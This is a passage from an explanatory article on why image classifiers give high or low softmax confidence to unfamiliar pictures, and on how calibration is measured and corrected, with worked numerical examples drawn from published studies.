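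Funk and Liu also tested EscherNet on patterns whose symmetry they had deliberately broken. They started with patterns from the group P2, which look the same after a half turn, and put a grey square into each repeating unit, away from the centres of rotation, so that the patterns no longer looked the same after a half turn. Even a small square changed EscherNet's label to P1, the group with no rotations or reflections, which is correct for the altered pattern. When the squares were large enough to dominate the pattern, the labels changed to groups with quarter turns, possibly because a square itself has that symmetry.

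EscherNet was trained on patterns that repeated four to eight times across the image. When Funk and Liu extended the range down to two repeats, accuracy fell to 62.6%, and the network put many patterns into the groups CMM and P6M regardless of their actual symmetry. The kaleidoscope pattern is symmetric around a single centre and doesn't repeat sideways, so it belongs to none of the 17 groups. EscherNet would still assign it to one of them because it also ends in a softmax.

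## How confidence changes as images depart from the training data

A classifier has to give the kaleidoscope pattern some label, but its confidence in that label can be low. Ideally, confidence would fall steadily as pictures became less like the training data. Two lines of research seem to disagree about whether it does. A theorem about a very common type of network shows that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings the network's confidence as close to 100% as we like. But when researchers measured networks' confidence, it was lower on average for unfamiliar pictures than for familiar ones.

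Both results are correct, and they differ mainly because of the length of the feature vector. The theorem relies on inputs that lengthen this vector without limit, whereas most unfamiliar pictures shorten it.

### Scaling an input without limit

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove the theorem for ReLU networks in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The theorem covers networks, such as ResNet-50, that combine ReLU with weighted sums and the usual ways of pooling neighbouring values.

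Take one picture, written as a list x of pixel values. Each ReLU in the network either passes its number on or outputs zero. Once we know which ones output zero for this picture, everything else is a weighted sum of weighted sums, which collapses into a single weighted sum per class:

logit for class k = (v_k · x) + a_k

All pictures with the same on-off pattern share the same weights v_k and constants a_k, and they fill a region with flat sides. The network is called piecewise linear because it has a finite number of these regions, with fixed weights and constants in each.

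Now multiply every value in x by a number α and let α grow, so that the input moves along a straight line. The regions are convex, which means that a straight line never re-enters a region it has left. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves. In that region,

logit for class k = α (v_k · x) + a_k

so each logit changes at a constant rate as α grows. The class with the highest rate eventually overtakes all the others, and its lead keeps growing. Softmax depends on these leads, so the class's softmax value approaches 100%.

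Suppose there are two classes, and in the last region the logits are 0.5α for "strawberry" and 0.3α + 1 for "apple":

| α | Strawberry logit | Apple logit | Top label and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.3 | apple, 69% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | tie, 50% |
| 20 | 10 | 7 | strawberry, 95% |
| 50 | 25 | 16 | strawberry, 99.99% |

Confidence first falls and then rises, and the label changes on the way. The theorem describes only where the line ends up.

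The argument works only if one class has a strictly higher rate than the rest. Two classes could tie if they had identical weights in the last region, which Hein and colleagues find hard to imagine in a normally trained network. They could also tie if x pointed in a direction where different weights give equal rates. Such directions take up no volume in the space of possible inputs, so the theorem holds for "almost any" x.

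Dividing all logits by a constant, a common way to reduce overconfidence, doesn't fix this. If we divide the logits in the example by 10, the confidence at α = 50 drops to 71%, but at α = 500 it is back above 99.99%. The overconfidence depends on how the network computes its logits, not on softmax alone. Hein and colleagues prove the opposite result for radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of bumps centred on the training examples. Far from all the examples, every bump is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and softmax gives each class about the same probability.

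### What the limits on pixel values change

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an image can't be scaled very far along the line. The pixel values of a medium-brightness image can only about double before they reach the maximum. Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't apply within this range, because the line may still have many regions to cross.

They tested how much protection the limits on pixel values give. They multiplied random noise by larger and larger factors until a network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It was 8.1 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, 9.9 for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, and 28.1 for SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. Most of the scaled inputs were no longer valid pictures, so they then moved the pixel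 values back into the range from 0 to 1. For noise scaled by 8.1, this sets about 88% of the colour values to the maximum, which leaves a mostly white picture with coloured specks. The networks still gave between 98.7% and 99.9% of the valid pictures a confidence above 95%.

So the limits on pixel values remove the guarantee of high confidence, but they don't rule it out. The specks came from a search for high confidence, though over only one number, and like fooling images they can't show what happens with pictures that nobody selected. For that, Hein and colleagues measured mean confidence on other collections and on smoothed noise:

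| Trained on | Own test pictures | Other collections | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 49.2% to 82.1% | 46.3% |
| SVHN | 98.0% | 72.2% to 73.2% | 72.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 73.8% to 80.0% | 82.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 53.1% to 59.2% | 61.4% |

Every network was less confident on average about unfamiliar pictures than about its own test pictures. But the averages stayed far above an even split across the labels, which would be 10% for the first three networks and 1% for the last. The highest figure for MNIST came from handwritten letters, which share strokes with digits. The network trained on CIFAR-10 was more confident about noise than about photographs of classrooms (73.8%), although noise is further from its training data by any ordinary standard.

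Hein and colleagues also trained networks to spread their confidence evenly across all classes when given noise. This lowered a CIFAR-10 network's confidence on noise from 82.5% to 10.0%, the lowest value possible with ten classes. Its confidence on photographs from CIFAR-100 barely changed, from 76.4% to 76.1%, and was 76.4% with a stronger version of the training, which searched near each noise image for the input with the highest confidence. On house numbers, confidence fell from 80.0% to 32.7%, and to 26.3% with the stronger version. Training a network to be less confident on one type of unfamiliar image therefore may or may not lower its confidence on another.

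### The length and direction of the feature vector

Why would confidence fall at all, when training never asks for it? Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, explain it by rewriting the logit. The dot product of two lists of numbers equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Leaving out the constants, which Pearce and colleagues found to be small in trained networks,

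logit for class k = (length of the feature vector) × (length of the weights for class k) × cos(angle between them)

The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Roughly, the length of the feature vector measures how strongly the network's features respond to a picture, and the angles measure how well the combination of features fits each class.

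Suppose a network has three classes, "chair", "sofa" and "lamp", whose weights all have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart. A feature vector that points exactly along the weights for "chair" has cosines of 1, −0.5 and −0.5:

| Feature vector | Length | Chair | Sofa | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along "chair" | 4 | 99.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Along "chair" | 1 | 69.1% | 15.4% | 15.4% |
| Along "chair" | 0.2 | 40.3% | 29.9% | 29.9% |
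| Halfway between "chair" and "sofa" | 4 | 49.9% | 49.9% | 0.1% |

The first three rows have the same angles, so the combination of features is equally typical of a chair in each. Only the length of the feature vector changes, and the softmax values become more even as it shrinks. At length zero, each class would get a third. Multiplying the length by 20 turns the third row into the first, and the theorem's scaling lengthens the vector in the same way. In a ReLU network without constants, multiplying the pixels by α multiplies the feature vector by exactly α.

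The last two rows have fairly similar top scores for different reasons. The features are weak in the third row and strong but conflicting in the fourth. The full set of softmax values distinguishes the two cases here, because "lamp" gets some probability when the features are weak but very little when they conflict between two other classes. With 1,000 classes the cases are harder to tell apart, because strong features that conflict among many classes can also spread the probability fairly evenly over many labels.

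Pearce and colleagues prove that shortening the feature vector lowers the top softmax value however the weights are arranged. Turning the vector away from the top class's weights can lower or raise that value. In their counterexample, the weights for three classes point up, left and right. A feature vector of length 1 that points directly to the right gives the right-hand class a softmax value of 66.5%. If we tilt the vector downwards, it fits that class less well, but it also moves away from the weights that point up, and confidence rises to about 70%.

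This can't happen if the weights are evenly spread, at least with two, three or very many classes. Pearce and colleagues show that training favours spreading the weights evenly, because this keeps the classes as far apart as possible. They found approximately this arrangement in trained networks, though related classes such as dog breeds were somewhat closer together. In a small experiment, they fixed the weights for three digit classes in various arrangements and trained the rest of the network. All the networks were about 99.5% accurate on digits, but only those with evenly spread or freely trained weights were good at giving images of clothes lower confidence than images of digits.

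Unfamiliar pictures have shorter feature vectors because they contain few of the patterns that separate the listed classes, so they produce weak responses. Those that do contain some of these patterns often have them in an unusual combination. Pearce and colleagues describe a deep network as a filter for features that matter to its task. Two-dimensional plots are the usual way to illustrate overconfidence far from the training data, but they don't show this effect because a network can extract few features from two numbers. The obvious way to move far from the data in such a plot is to make the numbers bigger, which would only make a picture brighter.

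### A test on random pictures

If a network works as a filter, the random inputs that get the highest confidence should look a little like its training images. Pearce and colleagues tested this by brute force, using images small enough to make that practical. They shrank the MNIST digits to 9 by 9 pixels, made every pixel black or white, and trained a small convolutional network on them. There are 2^81 possible images of this kind, or about 2.4 × 10^24. They drew 2^27 of these at random, about 134 million, and collected the five with the highest confidence for each digit.

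These pictures were noisy, but all of them had features that resembled the digit in question. The search was unguided, unlike the one that produces evolved fooling images, so the result is good evidence about what the network responds to. It is weaker evidence about how rarely the network gives high confidence to nonsense, because the team displayed only the top few pictures. The pictures were also tiny, and a viewer who knows that one scored high for "3" may easily see a 3 in it.

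### When an unfamiliar picture has familiar features

Pearce and colleagues trained a network on a few classes from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and then showed it handwritten digits. When ankle boots were among the classes, the network consistently gave the digits feature vectors like those of boots and labelled them "ankle boot" with high confidence. They call this feature overlap. If a digit and a boot have the same feature vector, they also have the same logits, so no score calculated from that vector can separate them.

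Confidence can also be high because an image's feature vector lies outside the range of the training images but in a region where softmax gives one class a high probability. For example, the vector may point in the same direction as the weights for "boot" and be longer than that of any real boot. A score based on how common similar feature vectors were in training could detect this case, but not overlap with the training vectors.

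Pearce and colleagues used this difference to estimate how much each cause matters. They trained ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on each of five collections and used the other four as unfamiliar pictures. Their first score was the entropy of the softmax values, which is high when the values are evenly spread and low when one class has nearly everything. For the second score, they fitted a statistical model to the training pictures' feature vectors and measured how common each new picture's feature vector was under that model. They attributed any gain in AUROC from the first score to the second to high-confidence softmax regions, and the second score's remaining shortfall from 100% to feature overlap.

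| Trained on | AUROC from softmax entropy | Points lost to softmax regions | Points lost to overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3% | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.7% | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 90.9% | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7% | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6% | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Mean | 88.4% | 4.2 | 7.4 |

(Pearce and colleagues print 0.7 for overlap on CIFAR-10. This must be a slip, because the second score's AUROC there was 89.3%, which leaves 10.7 points, and the mean of 7.4 requires the same figure.)

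On average, overlap caused more of the loss than the high-confidence regions that the theorem and the two-dimensional plots emphasize. Most of the loss came from overlap for the three collections of photographs, but from the softmax regions for digits and clothes. A network for everyday photographs is therefore more likely to make mistakes because of shared features than because of extremely long feature vectors.

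The method probably overstates overlap somewhat, because it also counts any failure of the statistical model as overlap. Pearce and colleagues tuned the model extensively to limit this. The figure for softmax regions also includes a separate problem. If some training pictures are ambiguous, the network learns to give them low confidence, so an unfamiliar picture has to score even lower to stand out.

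Pretraining almost eliminated both losses. Pearce and colleagues took an EfficientNet trained on ImageNet and trained it further on one of five collections (satellite images, tissue samples, pets, flowers or bean leaves), again using the other four as unfamiliar images. The mean AUROC was 99.5% with softmax entropy and 100.0% with the statistical model. A network that has learned features for 1,000 classes has more ways to distinguish new subjects from familiar ones. But satellite images and pets are also very easy to tell apart, so the result may not extend to images more like the training data, such as a dog breed that isn't among the classes.

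### Reversion to the best constant guess

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) propose that a network's output tends towards the best constant guess as the features fade. This is the single answer that would give the lowest average training penalty if the network had to ignore the picture. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, it is the share of each class in the training data. If 70% of the training pictures show chairs and 30% show sofas, always answering 70% chair and 30% sofa gives an average penalty of 0.61, compared with 0.69 for an even split and 0.76 for 90% chair and 10% sofa.

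If all classes are equally common in the training data, the best constant guess gives each class the same probability, so a classifier that reverts to it has low confidence. Confidence can be high when some classes are much more common than others. For example, a medical classifier whose training scans were 95% healthy would revert to 95% "healthy" on an image that gives it no usable information.

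The formula for the logit shows how this could happen. As the feature vector shrinks towards zero, each logit approaches the constant for its class, so the constants determine the output. Kang and colleagues tested both parts of this explanation in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. When they rotated digits or added noise to photographs, the features in the later layers got weaker, and the effect grew with each layer. When they set the features near the end of the network to zero, the remaining constants produced an output close to the best constant guess. They saw the same trends in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet pictures and tested on sketches and artistic renditions.

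Their main experiment used seven collections of pictures and one of Amazon reviews. The changes included added noise, sketches in place of photographs, clip art in place of product pictures, and skin photographs from another country. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it from the training set and averaged the probability it gave to the correct answer. A result of 0.5 means the classifier cannot distinguish the two sets, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

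For classifiers, they measured the distance to the best constant guess with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p × ln(p/q) over the classes, where p is the network's softmax value for a class and q is the guess's value for it. With ten equally common classes, the distance is about 1.99 for an output of 95% on one class and the rest spread evenly, about 0.51 for 50% on one class, and 0 for an even split. Across the collections, the average distance tended to shrink as the test sets became less familiar.

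Kang and colleagues tested networks that predict a number together with a margin of error, and found that on unfamiliar inputs the outputs moved towards the networks' best constant guess, not simply towards zero. That guess has a wide margin, because it must cover all the training examples, and the predicted margin grew on unfamiliar inputs. A softmax's even split can't show this, because the simplest explanation, that all the outputs shrink towards zero, would produce the same split.

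Kang and colleagues also report two exceptions. In the first, they altered MNIST digits slightly, in the way most likely to cause errors. A classifier could easily tell the altered digits from ordinary ones, but the features were stronger than usual and the outputs moved away from the constant guess. The second involved a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. Blurring the faces produced the expected reversion, but adding impulse noise (random specks) made the features stronger and the estimated ages higher. They suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. If so, the specks produced strong features because they shared a feature with old faces, much as the digits shared features with ankle boots.

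In nearly all of these test sets, the pictures still had a correct label, because they showed objects on the classifier's list in forms such as sketches or blurred photographs. The experiments therefore show that confidence tends to fall when a listed object becomes harder to recognise, which is less surprising than a fall for pictures that fit no label. The reported trends are averages over each test set, and individual pictures can depart from them.

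Builders can make use of reversion by choosing what the network reverts to. Kang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to predict the reward for each possible answer: +1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. A network that named a class without looking at the picture would earn −3.5 on average (a 10% chance of +1 and a 90% chance of −4), so the best constant guess ranks declining highest. As they added noise to the pictures, the network declined more often. An ordinary classifier trained with cross-entropy almost never declined, even when it could earn the same rewards. Its best constant guess is an even split over the ten classes, and it still has to name one of them.

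### Transformers and networks trained without labels

The theorem does not cover most vision transformers, because they use layer normalisation. This operation subtracts the mean from a list of numbers inside the network and divides by their spread, so doubling every number in the list leaves the result unchanged. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that the logits after such a step stay within fixed limits however far we scale the input. Batch normalisation, which ResNet-50 uses, does not limit the logits in this way, because it rescales new images by fixed amounts saved from training.

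*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that a single layer normalisation anywhere in an infinitely wide network keeps the expected output below a limit that depends on the training data. The theory assumes a squared-error loss, whereas classifiers normally use cross-entropy. The paper also shows that the limit depends on how training proceeds, since among weights that fit the training data equally well, some give arbitrarily large outputs. In its experiments with small networks fitted to simple curves, the outputs of networks without layer normalisation continued in a straight line beyond the data, while the outputs of those with it soon levelled off.

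A classifier can be very confident even when the size of its logits is limited. With ten classes, a top logit of 10 and the rest at 0 give the top class a softmax score of 99.96%. Gupta and colleagues found evolved noise images that a vision transformer scored with very high confidence, so such scores are possible for valid images.

Layer normalisation may also weaken the tendency towards low confidence. The standard vision transformer applies it immediately before the final weighted sums, which fixes the feature vector's length apart from a learned rescaling of its entries. The vector can therefore shrink much less. If such a network gives an unfamiliar picture low confidence, the cause must be mostly the angles between the feature vector and the classes' weight vectors. Kang and colleagues still saw the usual weakening of features in small image networks with layer normalisation, but the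 only transformer they tested worked on text.

*LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (Das and Chaudhari, 2026) measures feature length in a vision transformer. The network learned from ImageNet pictures without labels. Training penalized it for giving different vectors to different crops of the same picture, while another part of the penalty kept the overall spread of lengths fixed. The penalty for a picture's crops is proportional to its squared vector length times the difference in direction between the crops' vectors. Suppose this difference is 0.1 for one picture and 0.4 for another, and the available lengths are 1 and 2. Giving the longer vector to the first picture makes the total penalty 4 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.4 = 0.8, while giving it to the second makes the total 1.7. So the network learns to give short vectors to pictures whose crops produce vectors in different directions.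 These pictures are often ambiguous or show a partly hidden object.

Das and Chaudhari then used only the length of the feature vector to separate ImageNet's validation pictures from other images. The AUROC was 0.99 for pictures averaged into coarse blocks and between 0.80 and 0.95 for sets such as galaxies, chest X-rays and retina scans. They could not detect mild blur or changes in contrast this way, because the network had learned in training to ignore them. A simple classifier built on the features correctly labelled 76.7% of all the ImageNet pictures and 91.8% of the tenth with the longest vectors. By the logit formula, a softmax on these features should tend to give shorter vectors lower confidence, but Das and Chaudhari did not test softmax values.

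Other networks trained without labels show a similar pattern. *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) describes two types of network trained on CIFAR-10. Their vectors were slightly shorter for new CIFAR-10 images than for the training images, and much shorter for CIFAR-100 images. The same pattern appeared when the networks were trained on CIFAR-100 and given CIFAR-10 images.

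How a network is trained can matter as much as its design. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but with different methods. Some recent methods that blend two pictures or paste part of one into another compressed the features and narrowed the range of the top logits, which made familiar and unfamiliar pictures harder to tell apart.

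Even where average confidence falls, some individual scores stay high. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) reports a long tail of overconfident answers from standard networks on clearly unfamiliar inputs. A low score for the kaleidoscope pattern could mean that the network detected few of its usual features, or that it detected strong features of several classes. A score of 96% requires only that the pattern share enough features with one class, such as "quilt", and not with competing classes.

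## Confidence as a probability of being right, and images with several defensible labels

The most natural reading of a 96% score is that 96 of every 100 such answers are right. Researchers can test this by counting the correct answers, provided every picture has one. The counts show that some networks' scores are too high and others' too low, and that a simple correction often helps. We can't learn much from these counts about the kaleidoscope pattern, and they are harder to interpret when a picture has several defensible labels.

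### Counting right answers in bins

Since the exact same confidence rarely occurs twice, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured calibration by sorting answers into ranges of confidence, called bins. They compared the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

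ECE = sum over all bins of (bin's share of the answers) × |share right − average confidence|

Suppose a classifier labels 100 pictures and we use three bins:

| Confidence | Pictures | Average confidence | Right answers | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 33% | 20 | 25% | 6 (30%) | 5 points | 0.2 × 5 = 1 |
| 33% to 67% | 30 | 50% | 12 (40%) | 10 points | 0.3 × 10 = 3 |
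| 67% to 100% | 50 | 90% | 40 (80%) | 10 points | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |

The ECE is 9 points, while the average confidence over all 100 pictures (65%) is only 7 points above the accuracy (58%). The overall gap is smaller because the classifier is underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in the other two, and these errors partly cancel in the averages. The ECE ignores the direction of each gap, so it counts both kinds of error in full.

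Errors can still cancel within a bin. Suppose 18 of 20 answers at 70% confidence are right, and 14 of 20 at 90%. A bin that holds all 40 has an average confidence of 80% and an accuracy of 80%, so its gap is zero, although the classifier was less confident in the group it got right more often. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, warn that the choice of bins can affect the result and that the ECE is unreliable on small test sets. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, while Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, used 15 bins with equal numbers of answers, so a one-point difference between two papers may come only from the binning.

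The ECE also covers only the top label, so a classifier can have an ECE of zero and still give badly wrong percentages to the labels ranked second to fifth. The Brier score covers every label. It takes the squared difference between each softmax value and the ideal value (1 for the right label and 0 for the others) and averages over the pictures, without bins.

### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues' remedy for poor calibration was to divide every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, before applying softmax:

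softmax_k = exp(z_k / T) / (exp(z_1 / T) + … + exp(z_K / T))

The builder first sets aside labelled pictures that the network hasn't trained on and records the network's logits for them. A search then finds the value of T that gives the lowest average cross-entropy loss on these pictures. The network itself doesn't change, and the builder uses the same T for every later picture. For logits of (2, 1, 0), the temperature has this effect:

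| Temperature | First label | Second label | Third label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 (no change) | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

A temperature above 1 makes the percentages more even, and one below 1 makes them less even. The order of the labels stays the same because dividing the logits by a positive number preserves their order, and so does the exponential. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) concludes that temperature scaling can't reduce accuracy. Nor can it increase accuracy. If "toilet seat" is the top label for a plate, it stays the top label at every temperature.

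Temperature scaling can, however, change which of two pictures has the higher confidence. If one picture has logits (2, 0, −20) and another has (3, 0, 0), their confidences are 88.1% and 90.9% at a temperature of 1, but 73.1% and 69.1% at a temperature of 2. The order reverses because the second picture has two other plausible labels, and both gain probability as the temperature rises, while the first picture has only one. Temperature scaling can therefore change an AUROC computed from confidence, though it never changes a picture's top-k list.

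### From overconfident to underconfident networks

A 2005 study found that the neural networks of its time were usually well calibrated on questions with two possible answers. Guo and colleagues found that this no longer held. On CIFAR-100, a five-layer network had an ECE of 4.85 points, while a much more accurate 110-layer ResNet had an ECE of 16.53 points, with average confidence well above its accuracy. Temperature scaling reduced the ResNet's ECE to 1.26 points. On ImageNet, it reduced the ECE of a 152-layer ResNet from 5.48 to 1.86 points.

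They traced the overconfidence to the training loss. Once a network labels nearly all its training pictures correctly, it can still lower the loss by becoming more confident. Raising its confidence in the right label from 90% to 99%, for example, reduces the loss on that picture from 0.105 to 0.010. Large networks can keep becoming more confident on the training pictures after that confidence is no longer justified on new ones. In one training run on CIFAR-100, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on test pictures rose, because the network was getting worse at estimating how often it was right.

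More flexible corrections did not do better. One that adjusted each class's logit using all the others raised the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 to 25.49 points, because it had to fit thousands of parameters to a few thousand images. Most of the miscalibration was general overconfidence, which a single parameter can correct.

The standard remark that "modern networks are overconfident" describes the networks of 2017. As Hekler and colleagues summarise it, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that newer designs such as vision transformers were more accurate and better calibrated. Hekler and colleagues then tested three older designs (ResNet-50, a vision transformer and the Swin Transformer) and three that they call current-generation models (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) on ImageNet. They used 90% of the validation pictures for testing and the other 10% to fit corrections.

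The newer networks were more accurate but had larger calibration errors, this time because they were underconfident. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time and had an ECE of 9.4 points, compared with 81.8% and 3.8 points for the vision transformer. After temperature scaling, their ECEs fell to 1.6 and 2.1 points. So when one of these newer networks gives answers a raw score of 80% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, it may be right more than 80% of the time.

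Hekler and colleagues did not establish the cause but list design, pretraining and training methods as possibilities. Label smoothing, a common training method, could plausibly contribute because it lowers the target for the correct label below 100%. With a smoothing strength of 0.05 and ten classes, the targets are 95.5% for the correct label and 0.5% for each of the others. A network that matches these targets will give about 95% confidence even for images it always classifies correctly.

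The pattern also depends on what the images show. When Hekler and colleagues trained four of the designs further on breast ultrasound, skin photographs, retina scans and chest X-rays, the more accurate networks again tended to be better calibrated. The two convolutional designs did best on all four collections. Knowing that a network is a ConvNeXt therefore isn't enough to tell whether its scores are too high or too low.

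### When the pictures change

Temperature scaling relies on later pictures resembling those used to fit T. Hekler and colleagues tested what happens when they don't, using 95 altered versions of ImageNet made with 19 kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur and pixelation, at five levels of severity. They also used two sets of new photographs. Another team had collected the first, ImageNet-V2, by the original method, and the second, ImageNet-A, contains pictures that a ResNet-50 gets wrong.

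Both the older and newer networks became less accurate as the corruption increased, but calibration worsened in the older ones and improved in the newer ones. Confidence generally falls more slowly than accuracy as pictures get harder, which narrows the gap between the two if a network starts out underconfident. On ImageNet-V2, the ECE of the newer networks was 2.2 to 3.7 points lower than on ordinary ImageNet, and that of the older networks was 1.6 to 5.1 points higher.

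This improvement is partly luck, and temperature scaling can undo it. Suppose a network's confidence averages 77% on ordinary photographs, where its accuracy is 86%, and 61% on foggy ones, where its accuracy is 60%. The fitted temperature will be below 1, to raise the confidence on ordinary photographs to about 86%. If the same temperature raises the confidence on foggy photographs to 72%, the gap between confidence and accuracy on them grows from 1 point to 12. Hekler and colleagues saw this kind of reversal in EVA, where temperature scaling increased the ECE by 1.8 points at the fourth level of corruption and by 3.4 at the fifth.

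Roschewitz and colleagues looked for corrections that work better when the images change. They trained 420 classifiers for eight tasks, four of them medical, and tested them on realistic changes such as a different scanner, a different country or drawings in place of photographs. They combined five training methods with ten ways of correcting the scores afterwards. The most reliable method for a single network was to include some unrelated pictures when fitting the correction. They used photographs from the Textures collection, about one for every ten ordinary pictures, even when the classifier was for mammograms or retina scans. Plain temperature scaling with these extra pictures did at least as well as a more elaborate method designed for such changes.

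The trick often worsened calibration on familiar pictures, probably because the textures shift the correction towards lower confidence, which suits a new scanner but is too cautious for the old one. It also often worsened calibration when Roschewitz and colleagues averaged the outputs of three networks. Calibrating each network in the ordinary way before averaging worked better. Starting from a large pretrained network such as DINOv2 or CLIP improved calibration whichever correction they used.

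A single temperature treats all pictures alike, so it can't lower the confidence only for strange ones. Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026), in *TrustMix*, make the correction depend on the picture. Their method measures how far the picture's feature vector lies from those of the training pictures and converts this distance into a weight between 0 and 1, which can only fall as the distance grows. Roughly,

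new logit = weight × (network's rescaled logit) + (1 − weight) × (average logit for that class in training)

A further step shrinks uncertain logits. Suppose we skip that step, the top logit is 12, and the other 999 logits and all the training averages are 0. With a weight of 1, the confidence is 99.4%. With a weight of 0.25, the top logit becomes 3 and the confidence drops to 2.0%. In practice, the training averages differ between classes, and the further step can shrink some classes' logits more than others, so this method can change the order of the labels.

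Ziomek and colleagues fitted all methods on ordinary pictures and then tested them on the most severe level of corruption. These are the calibration errors, in points, for two of the networks:

| | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, corrupted | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 5.8 | 2.8 | 6.3 | 28.8 |
| Temperature scaling | 3.4 | 10.1 | 4.1 | 22.5 |
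| TrustMix | 1.8 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 19.2 |

The ImageNet network is a vision transformer, and the CIFAR-100 network is a wide version of ResNet. On corrupted pictures, temperature scaling made the ImageNet network's calibration much worse and the CIFAR-100 network's somewhat better, as we would expect if the ImageNet network was already underconfident and the CIFAR-100 network overconfident. TrustMix avoided the damage on ImageNet, although its advantage over no correction is within the margin of error. On CIFAR-100, even TrustMix left an error of 19 points.

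This works only if the distance is informative. On ImageNet, its rank correlation with the network's loss was 0.39, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. The distance also can't show when different things share features, so a kaleidoscope pattern with the features of a quilt would still get most of its original confidence score for "quilt".

### Pictures with no right label

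The corrupted and unusual pictures in these tests all had a right label. A foggy photograph of a container ship still shows a container ship, so researchers could count how often the networks were right. If the pictures fit none of the labels, every answer is wrong, so the share of right answers in every bin is zero and the ECE equals the average confidence. Even the lowest confidence that softmax can give is then too high, because it is above zero.

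A classifier's calibration on a mixture of images depends on the proportion of each kind. Suppose a classifier gives 1,000 photographs 90% confidence and labels 900 of them correctly, which is perfect calibration. If users also submit 100 kaleidoscope patterns, and the classifier labels them all wrongly with 90% confidence, only 900 of the 1,100 answers are right, or 82%. With 500 patterns, accuracy falls to 60%. A builder who knew the proportions could lower the scores to match, but the photographs would then get 82% or 60% confidence even though the classifier still labels about 90% of them correctly.

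A good ECE on ordinary photographs therefore doesn't mean that a network's confidence will be reliable on patterns. Two networks could return identical scores for every photograph in ImageNet's validation set, and so have the same ECE there, while one labeled kaleidoscope patterns with 5% confidence and the other with 95%.

### Pictures that divide people

Calibration also becomes less clear when people disagree about the right answer. Most collections store one label per picture, which hides any disagreement. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) measured this disagreement for the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10, which are only 32 by 32 pixels and sometimes hard to make out. They collected 511,400 judgements from over 2,500 people, about 51 per picture. People had to choose one of the ten labels for each picture they saw. The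 resulting collection, CIFAR-10H, gives every label's share of the votes for each picture.

They compared a network with these votes by averaging the cross-entropy loss over all the votes on each picture. If people split 70% to 30% between "cat" and "dog", a network that returns 99% "cat" and 1% "dog" gets a penalty of 1.39, even though its top label agrees with the majority. That is more than twice the penalty for a network that returns the voters' split.

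Ordinary training did not produce human-like splits. VGG, an older convolutional network, had an average penalty of 0.71. Further training with single labels reduced this to 0.54, and further training with the human votes reduced it to 0.34. The average can't reach zero, because even a network that copied a split vote exactly would receive a penalty. Across eight network designs, training on the votes also made networks much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right.

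Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, tested eight newer networks on CIFAR-10H and on FER+, a collection of small grey photographs of faces, each sorted into eight emotions by up to ten people. They trained the networks on single labels and compared their uncertainty with the spread of human votes. The rank correlations were between 0.24 and 0.55, so the networks tended to be less confident about pictures that divided people, but with many exceptions. Disagreement between the networks matched the spread of human votes only slightly better.

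They also found that all eight networks chose the same label for 83.5% of the pictures in CIFAR-10H, while the human voters were unanimous on only 35.7%. For 50.4% of the pictures, the networks all agreed but the people did not. On FER+, the networks were unanimous on 56.3% of the pictures and the people on 28.0%, and for 33.5% only the networks were unanimous.

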